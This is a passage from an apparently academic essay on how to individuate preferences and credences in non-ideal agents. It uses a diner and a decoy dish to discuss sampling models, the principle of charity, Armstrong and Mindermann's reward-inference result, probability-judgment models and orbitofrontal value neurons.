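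Staffel leans towards the bundle strategy, in which we work out which states satisfy all the norms together and then measure the distance to the nearest one. We can try this on the diner, who chooses eggplant over Xi'an noodles 60% of the time from the short menu and 45% of the time from the long one. We describe her with four numbers, which are the strength of her preference for eggplant on the short and long menus, followed by how often she chooses it from each. On the structural reading she always prefers eggplant, so the numbers are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.45. On the dispositional reading her preference strengths match her choice frequencies, so the numbers are 0.6, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.45.

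An ideal agent's preference doesn't vary with the menu, and her choices match it, so her four numbers are all equal. If an ideal preference has to be a strict ranking, they must all be 1 or all be 0. If it can be a tendency of any strength, they can all be 0.5, for example. The absolute distances to the nearest ideal agent are:

| What an ideal preference can be | Structural reading | Dispositional reading |
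|---|---|---|
| A strict ranking | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| A tendency of any strength | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The structural reading is closer to the ideal if preferences are rankings, and the dispositional reading is closer if they are tendencies. To use closeness to decide what the diner's preferences are, we would already need to know what preferences are. (This comparison leaves out how well she uses her information, which has no obvious place on the same scale.)

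### When meeting another condition makes things worse

Counting or weighing standards also assumes that it is better to meet more of them. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that this assumption can be false. According to their theory of the second best, if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the others may make the outcome worse. Suppose a monopoly runs a factory that pollutes a river, and the government can't limit the pollution. Breaking up the monopoly would bring the market closer to perfect competition, but prices would fall, output would rise and the river would get dirtier. This harm could outweigh the benefit of cheaper goods.

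*What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* applies the formal model behind the theory to problems about belief, including some about credences. Schwarz gives a simpler example in *DiPaolo on second best epistemology*. An ideal agent never makes a mistake when she divides a restaurant bill, so checking the result would waste her time. The rest of us should sometimes check. Someone who imitated the ideal agent by never checking would be more like her in one respect but would pay the wrong amount more often.

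The same is true of rules for forming new credences. In *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, Staffel (2017) extends the standard models of ideal agents and shows that non-ideal agents don't always get the best results by forming new credences with the same rules as ideal agents.

The decoy effect may be another case. The agent in Howes and colleagues' model can't calculate exactly what a gamble is worth, so she already falls short of the ideal in one way. She could satisfy IIA by ignoring how the gambles rank against one another, but in their simulation she would then earn less on average. An agent with perfect arithmetic could ignore the ranks without earning less.

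This undermines any argument that one reading is better because it has the diner meeting more of the ideal standards. It is less of a problem for a measure like Staffel's, which she ties to the benefits of being less incoherent. But to build such a measure for the diner, we would have to say what she gains from stable preferences that she can't fully reach, or from choices that match her changing preferences.

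### Is it a bias to prefer the rational reading?

Aronowitz argues that even if we could show that the diner is more rational on one reading, this wouldn't be a good reason to adopt it. Researchers in this field disagree about which of our behaviours are rational and whether we are rational on the whole. Someone who always adopts the more rational reading has partly answered these questions before looking at the evidence. This bias is large when one reading makes the diner far more rational, and when it makes her only slightly more rational, the difference is too small to decide much.

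Aronowitz once heard a defender of preferring rational readings ask whether a psychological theory even explains a behaviour if it doesn't explain why the behaviour is rational. If it doesn't, preferring rational readings is like preferring theories that explain things, which is normal in science. Aronowitz replies that scientists ask how something can be explained and don't usually dispute whether it should have an explanation, as geologists don't with volcanic eruptions. But psychologists do argue about whether people's choices are rational, so they can't treat a rational explanation as the only kind that counts.

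Davidson and Dennett would see less of a bias here, as would the philosopher David Lewis. If a man stirs salt into his coffee, tastes it and grimaces, we say that he mistook the salt for sugar, not that he wanted salty coffee and disliked getting it, because the mistake makes sense of what he did. Philosophers call this way of choosing an interpretation the principle of charity. Davidson thinks we have to use it, because if we couldn't find a large degree of consistency and good sense in someone's behaviour, we would have no grounds for saying that he had beliefs and desires at all.

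In 1974 Lewis asked how we could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires if we knew every physical fact about him. One of his constraints was that the beliefs and desires we ascribe should give him good reasons for what he does. Dennett holds that something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent.

If any of these philosophers is right, making sense of the diner is part of finding out what she prefers. A large difference in rationality between two readings, which worries Aronowitz most, would then be the strongest reason to choose the more rational one. This seems right for wild readings, such as the suggestion that the diner hates all food and orders it to punish herself, which nobody would take seriously. But Aronowitz's objection still applies to finer disputes, because a person can have beliefs and desires without being as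 rational as possible. Psychologists should be able to investigate whether people are mostly sensible with occasional lapses or somewhat worse than that, and they can't if they always interpret doubtful cases in the person's favour.

### What charity would say about the diner

Charity seems at first to support the structural reading. On that reading, the diner has a good reason to switch to Xi'an noodles, because the Lanzhou noodles gave her a hint that she likes the Xi'an noodles more than she had thought. On the dispositional reading, she switches because she has a different preference when the menu is longer, which does little to make the switch seem sensible.

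But we also usually assume that people know what they believe and want, and Davidson defended this assumption too. The structural reading conflicts with it, because on that reading the diner's ranking is hidden from her. To apply charity, we would have to decide whether not knowing what she likes is more forgivable than liking different things on different menus. We met the same problem of weighing standards when measuring closeness.

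Davidson and Dennett might say that charity doesn't have to narrow the choice to one interpretation. Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Dennett wrote in 1991 that two interpretations of someone could differ substantially without any deeper fact making one correct.

This would remove the individuation problem, but also some of the claims about approximate rationality that researchers hoped to make. Temperatures of 20°C and 10°C are 68° and 50° in Fahrenheit, so calling one day "twice as hot" as the other describes the scale, not the weather. If the two readings of the diner are like two scales, then "her preferences satisfy IIA" is like "twice as hot", because it is true on one reading and not on the other.

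### Tiny agents and massive sampling

Simplicity looks more promising, because Aronowitz grants that it sometimes favours one reading. She describes two extreme cases. In one, a person's choices vary so much that a structural theorist has to suppose very little information gets through the barrier. The inner agent who makes the decisions then knows almost nothing, and the variation in what reaches her influences the choice far more than she does. Aronowitz calls this the tiny agent model. In the other, a person's choices are so consistent that a dispositional theorist has to adopt the massive sampling model, in which the person draws an enormous number of samples for each choice.

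Take again the diner whose samples each favour eggplant with probability 0.6, and who goes with the majority.

| Samples per order | Orders eggplant | Same order on two visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 11 | 75% | 63% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 96% |

If she draws one sample, her orders on two visits match hardly more often than two coin tosses do. Saying that she has a fixed preference for eggplant would explain little about what she orders. If she draws 101 samples, she orders eggplant almost every time, and saying that she prefers eggplant would tell us nearly as much as describing her tendency to draw samples. Aronowitz concludes that, other things being equal, such considerations favour the dispositional reading when behaviour is erratic and the structural reading when it is consistent.

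Simplicity does not obviously separate the readings, even at the extremes, because they are two labellings of one model, with the same equations and the same number of adjustable quantities. If 101 samples seem excessive, we can replace them with a single sample that favours eggplant 98% of the time. That is a different and simpler model, but someone who accepts it can still call the tendency a preference. The main objection to the massive sampling model is therefore its number of samples. Aronowitz's argument is stronger as a point about explanation, because at each extreme, what one of the readings calls a "preference" does little to help us understand the choices.

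She doesn't think people are at either extreme. The decoy effect has been found in so many kinds of decisions that our choices can't be fully consistent, but we generally choose too well to be merely erratic. Psychologists also disagree about how consistent people are, so we may not know where on the scale to place them.

The same person can also be more consistent in some choices than in others. The diner may hesitate between eggplant and Xi'an noodles on every visit but never between eggplant and a plate of raw onions. If we chose the reading by how consistent she was, we would treat her preference for eggplant over onions as a ranking and her preference for eggplant over noodles as a tendency. We could hardly ask whether such a mixture satisfied IIA.

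The subject matter can make one reading more natural even when the mathematics is the same. Some psychologists model learning as sampling from the space of all possible theories. Aronowitz finds the dispositional reading clearly better for these models, partly because the space is so large that it is hard to believe a learner has it all in her head. The space also exists whether or not anyone represents it, so we don't need to locate it inside her. A person's preferences, by contrast, should be in her if they exist anywhere.

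### Noise, bias and the choice of sampler

The kind of error a sampler makes also matters. Noise is random error, which tends to cancel out as the diner draws more samples. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and some kinds remain however many samples she draws. Suppose her hidden ranking puts eggplant first, but noodles come to mind more easily, so 60% of her samples favour noodles. With one sample she orders noodles 60% of the time, and with 101 samples 98% of the time. On the structural reading, thinking for longer takes her further from what she prefers. We can describe her this way, but we would also need to explain why her samples misrepresent her ranking. Aronowitz therefore thinks that the structural reading fits best where repeated sampling brings the agent closer to the underlying ranking, and that large or complicated biases make it more awkward.

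She illustrates the point with two standard methods of sampling by a random walk, in which each step depends only on the current position. In the usual form of Metropolis–Hastings sampling, the walker proposes a step of some fixed typical size in a random direction. If the new position is at least as probable as the current one, it moves there. If the new position is, say, only a third as probable, it moves with probability ⅓ and otherwise stays where it is. In slice sampling, the walker picks a random height between zero and the probability curve at its current position, then jumps to a random point among all those where the curve is at least that high, so the size of its jumps adapts to the shape of the curve.

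Both methods eventually visit each position in proportion to its probability, but over a short walk they can cover very different ranges. Suppose all the numbers from 0 to 100 are equally probable and the walker starts at 0. With Metropolis–Hastings steps of one point, she will usually still be within about ten points of zero after a hundred steps. With pure slice sampling, she could be anywhere after one jump, because the probability curve is flat and every point is high enough to be chosen. We therefore have to mention the step size as well as the probabilities to explain the results of the Metropolis–Hastings walk. Aronowitz thinks this makes the dispositional reading comparatively more attractive for that method, though she notes that other differences between the methods might favour the structural reading.

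Anchoring is a likely example of such a walk in people. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Falk Lieder and colleagues explain anchoring as a sampling walk that stops early. The person starts from the number she has just seen and adjusts it step by step towards values that seem more probable to her. Since each step takes time, she stops while the starting point still influences her estimate.

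Suppose, with made-up numbers, that her beliefs centre on 30 and each step removes, on average, a tenth of the remaining distance. After ten steps, walks that began at 65 average about 42, and walks that began at 10 average about 23. After forty steps, the two averages are less than a point apart. But if a thousand people start at 65 and stop after ten steps, their average is still about 42, so averaging over many people removes the noise but leaves the bias. A longer walk removes the bias, but the noise remains because each person's estimate is still wherever her own walk happens to stop.

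Aronowitz's remarks about samplers therefore support both readings of anchoring. The estimates depend heavily on the starting point and the number of steps, which favours the dispositional reading. The structural reading fits best with the fact that a longer walk would, on average, bring the person closer to 30 wherever she started. It is also natural to say that the wheel taught her nothing about Africa and so left her credences unchanged. But if she had to bet just after the wheel stopped, she would probably bet on the number she had reached, and for Ramsey, probability measures the beliefs on which we are prepared to act.

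## What choices, judgments and response times can identify

Besides recording what the diner orders, a psychologist can time her decisions, or ask her the same question several times and see how much her answers vary. Such data can help when two different models predict the same orders, which is a case of mimicry. For example, a diner who draws 101 samples may order eggplant about as often as one who draws a single, more reliable sample. If sampling takes time, timing their decisions should distinguish them.

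The structural and dispositional readings of the diner differ only in their labels, so they make the same predictions about orders, response times and everything else. In practice it can be hard to tell whether a dispute is only about labels or also about predictions, and psychologists have argued about this before.

### Anderson's argument about mental images

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether people imagine things with something like pictures or something like sentences. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had shown people pairs of drawings of objects made of cubes and asked whether the two objects had the same shape. The larger the angle between the objects, the longer people took to answer. People could produce these response times by rotating a mental picture, or by storing a description of the object and changing its stated orientation a few degrees at a time.

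In 1978 John Anderson, who later proposed rational analysis, argued that such a rival is always available. Suppose a model stores information in one format and applies some process to it. We can build a second model that uses any other format that preserves the same distinctions. The second model translates its information into the first format, applies the original process and translates the result back. The change in process offsets the change in representation, so both models give the same answers. Zynda's agent, who stores 6.4 instead of 0.6 and converts it before betting, is a simple case. Anderson concluded that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether mental images are pictures or descriptions.

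Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1979 that giving the same answers is not enough, because psychologists also want to know the steps by which people reach their answers, and translation adds steps. Anderson could suppose that the translations are too fast to notice, or change the speed of other steps to compensate, but then he would be choosing the times to fit the experiment. Pylyshyn thought we need independent reasons for saying which operations are basic in the mind and how long they take.

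This is a good reply to rivals built by translation, since each contains the original model plus extra machinery. It doesn't help with relabelling, which adds no machinery or steps. Anderson later argued for rational analysis, which starts from the problem a person faces, partly because mental mechanisms are hard to identify from behaviour. If Aronowitz is right, rational analysis faces a similar difficulty, because it still requires specifying which part of the person is her utility.

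### One set of choices, opposite desires

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that choices reveal little about desires if we assume nothing about how rational the chooser is. It focuses on machines that learn what people want by watching what they do.

In their framework, a reward function R represents the person's utility by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A policy specifies what she does in every situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. We observe the policy and want to infer the planner and reward function that produced it.

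Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because for any reward we can choose a planner that produces the observed policy. Suppose a diner always orders eggplant from the short menu and Xi'an noodles from the long one. Here are three of the descriptions that fit her.

| Planner | Reward | What the diner is like |
|---|---|---|
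| Picks the highest reward | 1 for whatever she orders, 0 for the rest | She always gets what she wants, which depends on the menu |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she orders, 0 for the rest | She always orders what she least wants |
| Ignores reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and follows a routine |

All three predict the same order from every possible menu, so watching her for longer can't separate them. (The first is close to the defence that treats a dish on a new menu as a new option.)

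A similar reversal works for any description, however sensible. Let −p be the planner that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative. If p and R produce the diner's orders, then −p and −R do too, because (−p)(−R) = p(R).

Two opposite accounts of how well an agent chooses can differ only in how they label its parts. Suppose a machine stores a number for each dish and orders the dish with the highest number. It chooses perfectly if the numbers measure how much it likes the dishes, and as badly as possible if they measure how much it dislikes them. Inspecting every part of the machine wouldn't tell us which account is right.

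The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help the diner. Regret here is the gap between the best result she could have had and the one she gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result of Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that a helper who maximises a reward function merely because it fits the diner's choices may cause at least half the largest possible regret.

### Why simplicity makes things worse

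When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. If a pair fits the diner, applying its planner to its reward function reproduces her orders, so the pair's shortest program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for her orders.

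The three strange pairs in the table are hardly any longer than that. If we have a program for her orders, a few more lines will turn it into a reward function that gives each order a 1, or into a planner that ignores rewards. This holds in any programming language where those extra lines are short.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible description is much longer. It might say that the diner prefers eggplant but that decoys mislead her. That requires information about which of her orders are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, which we don't need in order to predict what she orders. They point out that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently in one study, and that people disagree about which answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles are rational. Separating a person's desires from her mistakes therefore seems to add information that was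 not in her behaviour. They also note that nobody has found a short method for doing it, which they count as evidence for their conjecture but not proof.

The conjecture is plausible, but even if it is false, we can't use simplicity to determine whether the diner wants what she orders or wants to avoid it. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds very little to a program's length. If each extra bit halves a description's probability, a ten-bit difference would still make the shorter description about a thousand times more probable. But which description is shorter may depend on the programming language, which is a poor basis for deciding what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains if we also count a program's running time.

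### Assumptions that would help

They argue that to get further, we need what they call normative assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone can't supply. Researchers often assume the softmax rule, on which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. If the diner orders eggplant 60% of the time and Xi'an noodles 40%, eggplant must then be worth ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 units, more to her. This assumption rules out the diner who wants to avoid whatever she orders.

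However, the decoy effect creates a problem for it. If adding Lanzhou noodles to the menu changes the split between the original dishes to 45 for eggplant and 55 for Xi'an noodles, the same calculation makes Xi'an noodles worth 0.20 units more than eggplant. To keep her values fixed, we would need another assumption about how decoys mislead people, or about which menu shows what she really likes.

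People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share some normative assumptions. Davidson's and Lewis's principle of charity seems to be one of them, though it helps more in ruling out the wilder descriptions of the diner than in choosing between the structural and dispositional readings.

Knowing how someone makes a decision can also help identify what she wants. In an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's, Alice is playing poker with Bob. Only one pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to please him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will win.

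The paper gives a short program for each Alice. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. These are different processes, so this is mimicry, and we could test for it by making Bob look nervous, because only the second Alice would then fold. But we can infer her desires from the program only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" stands for that chance. If it stood for her chance of losing, the first program would describe someone who wanted to lose.

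### Two explanations of cautious estimates

A debate about probability judgments shows the extent to which better data can help distinguish models that mimic each other. People's estimates tend to be too close to 50%. For example, they overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones.

Costello and Watts (2018), in *Probability Theory Plus Noise*, explain this by random errors in counting. To judge how likely rain is, a person recalls or imagines some days and reports the proportion that were rainy. For each day there is a small probability d that she counts it wrongly, as dry when it was rainy or as rainy when it was dry. If a proportion P of the days she draws on are rainy, the probability that she counts a given day as rainy is

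(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d,

which is also her average estimate.

In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) suppose instead that she counts correctly and then allows for having so few samples. In their model, a person with N samples behaves as if she had seen b extra successes and b extra failures. If S of her samples are rainy, she reports (S + b)/(N + 2b). (This is the standard Bayesian estimate given a beta prior with both parameters equal to b.) Someone who throws one ball at a coconut and hits it shouldn't conclude that she will never miss, and with b = 1 she puts her chance of hitting it at ⅔. Since S is NP on average, the average estimate is (NP + b)/(N + 2b).

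The two averages are equal whenever d = b/(N + 2b). For example, if N = 10 and b = 1, they are equal when d = 1/12. When P is 0.8, the agent who miscounts then gives an average estimate of 10/12 × 0.8 + 1/12 = 0.75, and the Bayesian sampler gives an average of (8 + 1)/12 = 0.75.

The models also make the same predictions about many combinations of judgments. By the laws of probability, the probabilities of rain and of wind must add up to the probability of both together plus the probability of at least one. In the simplest version of each model, the biases on the two sides cancel, so average judgments should obey this law, and experiments have found that they do. The biases don't cancel in every combination. For example, the average judgments for "rain and wind" and "rain without wind" should add up to d more than the average judgment for "rain".

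Yet the models differ on whether the bias is rational. Costello and Watts treat it as a side effect of noise in an otherwise rational process. Zhu and colleagues hold that a rational person with few samples should show some bias of this kind, because it makes her estimates more accurate on average. This resembles the dispute about the diner, but here the two sides describe different processes, so we can look for cases where their predictions differ.

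### Icy days and frosty days

Zhu and colleagues looked at conditional judgments, such as how likely a frosty day is to be icy too. In Costello and Watts's earlier model of these judgments, a person counts the frosty days and then works out what proportion of them were icy, with possible errors about both. The Bayesian sampler considers only frosty days and adjusts the result as before.

Suppose 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 8% are both, so the correct answer is 0.8. With the same N, b and d, the Bayesian sampler's average answer is 0.75. The agent who miscounts counts about 16.7% of days as frosty and 7.6% as both, so her average answer is 7.6/16.7, or about 0.46. Her average is this low because nearly half of the days she counts as frosty were not frosty.

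Her judgments are still consistent in some ways. If we average her mean estimates for ice on frosty days and on other days, weighted by her estimates of how common those days are, we get her mean estimate for ice overall. For the Bayesian sampler, the same calculation gives a figure about 0.04 higher than its mean estimate for ice overall.

Zhu and colleagues tested four requirements of probability theory that the counting-error model, unlike their Bayesian sampler, predicts people will meet on average. In their first experiment, 59 participants judged how often English weather was "icy", "frosty", "normal" or "typical", alone and in combination. The Bayesian sampler predicts positive deviations from the requirements for "icy" and "frosty", which are rare and closely related, and negative deviations for "normal" and "typical", which are common. Seven of the eight deviations were reliably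 different from zero in the predicted direction. The Bayesian sampler also best fit the average judgments of 40 participants, compared with 18 for the counting-error model.

The second experiment had 84 participants and used less closely related descriptions, such as "cold" and "rainy". The four requirements could not distinguish the models in this experiment, but the Bayesian sampler still fit 52 of the participants better. Fitting the models to individual answers instead of averages gave less clear results. The Bayesian sampler did better if people drew no more than about 17 samples. With more samples allowed, the models did equally well in the first experiment and the counting-error model did better in the second.

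These results are stronger evidence against one account of conditional judgments than against counting errors in general. Zhu and colleagues noted that a slightly modified counting-error model can also match their average predictions for conditional judgments. For instance, if a person picks out the frosty days correctly and makes mistakes only about which of them were icy, her average answer is again 0.75.

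### How much the answers vary

In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues found a better test, which measures how much a person's answers vary when she is asked the same question again. In the counting-error model, the errors occur before she adds up her N samples. If her average answer is m, her count therefore varies as it would if a proportion m of the days were rainy, and the variance of her answers is m(1 − m)/N.

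The Bayesian sampler adjusts her answer after counting. The variation in her count depends on the true proportion P, and the adjustment multiplies that variation by N/(N + 2b), which equals 1 − 2d. The variance of her answer is therefore (1 − 2d)²P(1 − P)/N. If m is her average answer, this variance equals m(1 − m)/N − d(1 − d)/N, which is below m(1 − m)/N by the same amount at every value of P.

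| P | Average answer | Variance with counting errors | Variance for the Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.0076 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.0250 | 0.0174 |
| 0.8 | 0.750 | 0.0188 | 0.0111 |
| 1 | 0.917 | 0.0076 | 0 |

The difference is clearest at the ends of the scale. If none of the sampled days had a certain kind of weather, the Bayesian sampler will always say 1/12, while the agent who miscounts will say 0 about 42% of the time, 10% about 38% of the time, and a higher number otherwise.

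We can run the test without knowing P by plotting the variance of each person's repeated answers against m(1 − m). Both models predict a straight line with a slope of 1/N, but the intercept is zero with counting errors alone and −d(1 − d)/N for the Bayesian sampler. Typing errors and misunderstood questions add variance, so they should push the line up and make the Bayesian adjustment harder to detect.

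Sundh and colleagues applied this test to the two experiments by Zhu and colleagues and to two new ones. One new experiment used other kinds of weather, and the other asked about future events such as an early British general election. Participants answered every question three times.

| Participants | Start of the line | Estimated samples (N) | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | −0.026 | 2.7 | 0.24 |
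| 84 | −0.007 | 6.7 | 0.35 |
| 69 | −0.024 | 3.1 | 0.29 |
| 111 | −0.006 | 6.4 | 0.29 |

The line started significantly below zero in all four experiments. This is good evidence that counting errors aren't the whole explanation and that people also adjust their estimates after counting. The small numbers of samples also fit the earlier finding that the Bayesian sampler describes individual answers better when samples are few.

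But the test doesn't rule out counting errors. They change a person's average and variance together, which moves her answers along the line without shifting it, so people might both miscount and adjust. Sundh and colleagues also acknowledge that some models with noise on a log-odds scale can, for some parameter values, produce a line starting below zero, as the Bayesian sampler can. Rounding might also contribute, since someone who rounds to 10% every time gives answers that don't vary even though their average is above zero. Sundh and colleagues did not preregister the work, and only 76 of the 323 participants had a significant result individually, though their simulations suggest that few more could be expected with three answers per question.

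Later models complicate the comparison. Zhu, Sundh and others have developed a version of the Bayesian sampler in which each sample depends on the one before, and which also predicts confidence and response times. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, tested the original Bayesian sampler against a model based on quantum probability. They argue for their own model and also report that people systematically overestimate probabilities. That would count against both of the older models in their simplest form, because each predicts that average judgments of an event and its opposite add up to exactly 1.

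Even if further work confirms the Bayesian sampler, we would still have to decide which number in it is the person's credence in rain. Zhu and colleagues call P, which is 0.8 in the example, the "underlying subjective probability". If P is her credence, her credences are coherent and only her reports are not. But if her credence is her overall tendency to give certain answers, 0.75 describes it better, and her credences break the laws of probability. Her credence could also be whatever she concludes today, which would be 0.67 if seven of her ten samples were rainy and 0.83 if nine were. The variance of her answers is the same whichever of these numbers we call her credence.

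### Fast choices and slow ones

Economists have used response times to find out what people prefer, as well as how they decide. Choice frequencies alone can be misleading, because a diner who orders eggplant more often than noodles may still prefer noodles. Suppose that her utilities are fixed and that random noise affects how good each dish seems to her at each visit. On 60% of visits eggplant seems better by 1 unit, and on the other 40% noodles seem better by 3. On average noodles are ahead by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units. If the noise averages out to zero, noodles have the higher utility.

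In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show how response times can help. They assume that a person decides faster when one option seems much better than the other, so her fast orders are the ones in which she felt a large difference. Suppose we time 100 of her orders and count how many she makes within various time limits.

| Time limit | Eggplant | Xi'an noodles |
|---|---|---|
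| 2 seconds | 30 | 10 |
| 4 seconds | 45 | 25 |
| None | 60 | 40 |

Let v be how much better eggplant seems on a given visit, with negative values when noodles seem better. The orders within two seconds are those in which v was further from zero than some amount z. We don't know what z is, but eggplant seemed better by more than z three times as often as noodles did. If eggplant is ahead at every time limit, and not just these three, the same is true in direction for every z. The average of v must then be positive, because it equals

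∫₀^∞ [Pr(v > z) − Pr(v < −z)] dz,

and the expression in brackets is never negative. So eggplant has the higher utility, whatever the shape of the noise. In the earlier example, she would order noodles quickly and eggplant slowly. Noodles would lead at short time limits and eggplant would lead overall, so the method would give no verdict.

Using response times improves on using choices alone, which can't reveal the diner's preference without an assumption about the shape of the noise. But the method still assumes that each dish has a utility and that her feelings on different visits average out to the difference in utility between the dishes. If those feelings are biased towards noodles, she may order them often and quickly, and the method will count this as a preference for noodles even if her hidden ranking puts eggplant first.

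A decoy could change the result too. Suppose the restaurant has sold out of Lanzhou noodles but leaves them on the menu, so the diner still chooses between two dishes. The method might find that eggplant has the higher utility when Lanzhou noodles aren't listed, but that Xi'an noodles have the higher utility when Lanzhou noodles are listed. That would be evidence against any model in which the menu doesn't affect how the dishes seem to her on average. But it wouldn't favour the structural reading over the dispositional one, or vice versa, since both predict the same orders at the same speeds.

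## What brain recordings and tests for sources of error can show

If the diner's orders don't show whether she has a fixed ranking of the dishes, recordings of her brain might. A neuroscientist might find something like a list, with a number for each dish, or only machinery that produces samples, like the pegs in the Galton box. Aronowitz thinks that finding an explicit, well-ordered list would count against the dispositional reading, but that failing to find one would not count against the structural reading.

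### An uneven test

The first half of this claim rests on simplicity. If the diner's brain contained a tidy ranking, it would be needlessly complicated to explain her orders over time by her tendency to sample from it. For the second half, Aronowitz relies on her view that ideal decision theory doesn't specify an agent's inner workings. A list of outcomes with numbers attached is one of a vast number of arrangements that would do the same job, so it would be surprising if the brain used that one. The theory also gives no reason to think that an explicit ranking is more real than one only implicit in how the brain works.

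By the laws of probability, if finding a list would support the structural reading, finding none must count against it. Suppose the structural and dispositional readings are the only candidates and we give each a credence of 0.5. Suppose also that a search would find a list 10% of the time if the structural reading is right and 1% of the time if the dispositional reading is right. Finding a list would raise our credence in the structural reading to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 0.91. Finding none would lower it to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.99), or about 0.48. The drop is slight as long as a list would be surprising on either reading.

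More seriously, Aronowitz's reason for the second half seems to undermine the first. She argues that our criteria for an explicit representation of preference can't be more precise than our notion of preference. But if that notion doesn't specify what an explicit ranking would look like, we may not recognise one when we find it. For example, we could describe the weights in Icard's network either as a compact store of credences or as the mechanism behind a tendency.

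Even an unmistakable list might not be a list of preferences. It could record how often the diner has eaten each dish, or which dishes her doctor recommends. Aronowitz concludes that we need a theory of what makes something a representation of preference, and that we can't get that theory from brain data alone.

### Neurons that track the value of juice

Neuroscientists have looked for values mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. In the experiments reported in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006), monkeys chose between juices offered in varying amounts. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of peppermint tea, it values the juice three times as much as the tea, drop for drop. The firing rates of some neurons varied with values measured this way.

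In *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) describe three groups of these neurons. "Offer value" cells track the value of one of the juices on offer, "chosen juice" cells track which juice the monkey picks, and "chosen value" cells track the value of that juice. The offer value cells are the best candidates for utilities, because researchers think they provide the main input to the decision.

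A later study by the same pair, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2007), is more relevant to the diner. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains the result with a restaurant example: some neurons respond to steak in the same way whether the alternative is salmon or lobster. If the diner had such neurons for eggplant and Xi'an noodles, and their responses stayed the same when Lanzhou noodles were added, the decoy would have to influence her somewhere between those signals and her order, which would fit the structural reading. However, the study changed what an option was paired with, which is different from adding a decoy to a pair.

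Other recordings fit the structural reading less well. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, point to a 1999 study by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, in which neurons responded more strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse than when it was better. Hayden and Niv think most findings favour a signal that depends on the alternatives. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, likewise found that when a second option appears, many neurons encode the difference in value between the two.

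Offer value cells also adapt to the range of values on offer. Suppose a cell can fire up to 10 times a second. If offers of a juice run from 0 to 2 drops, the cell fires 10 times a second for 2 drops. If they run from 0 to 10 drops, it fires only twice a second for the same 2 drops. We therefore can't infer an offer's value from the firing rate unless we also know the range.

This adaptation would distort choices if nothing corrected for it, but Rustichini and colleagues report that changing the range doesn't affect preferences. They infer that the decision circuit makes the correction. If so, the firing of the offer value cells is not a stable utility by itself, though it might be one when combined with the correction.

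### Changing choices with an electric current

A brain signal can rise and fall with value without encoding it. For example, Hayden and Niv note that better rewards also prompt more attention and more vigorous movement. They compare the brain to a swarm of bees choosing a new home. Possible sites differ in about 20 respects, but a scout typically checks only three or four, and checks them poorly. If a site seems good enough, she signals how good it is, and the sites then compete for supporters. Someone who recorded the scouts' signals would find them weakly correlated with each site's overall value, even though no bee had worked out that value.

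In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested whether value signals affect choices by electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between juices. Neurons for different juices are mixed together, so a current can't target the cells for one juice alone. The researchers used range adaptation to get around this.

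Suppose the cells for juices A and B each have a firing range of 10 spikes a second, and the current adds one spike a second to both groups. If the offers of A span 10 units of value, the extra spike has the same effect as raising the value of A by 1 unit. If the offers of B span only 4 units, it has the same effect as raising the value of B by 0.4. The current should therefore push the monkey towards A. More generally, Ballesta and colleagues predict that

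δρ = (δr/Δr) × (ΔV_A − ΔV_B)/u_B,

where ρ is the number of units of B that are worth one unit of A, and δρ is the change in ρ. The current adds δr to a firing range of Δr, the two offers have value ranges ΔV_A and ΔV_B, and one unit of B is worth u_B.

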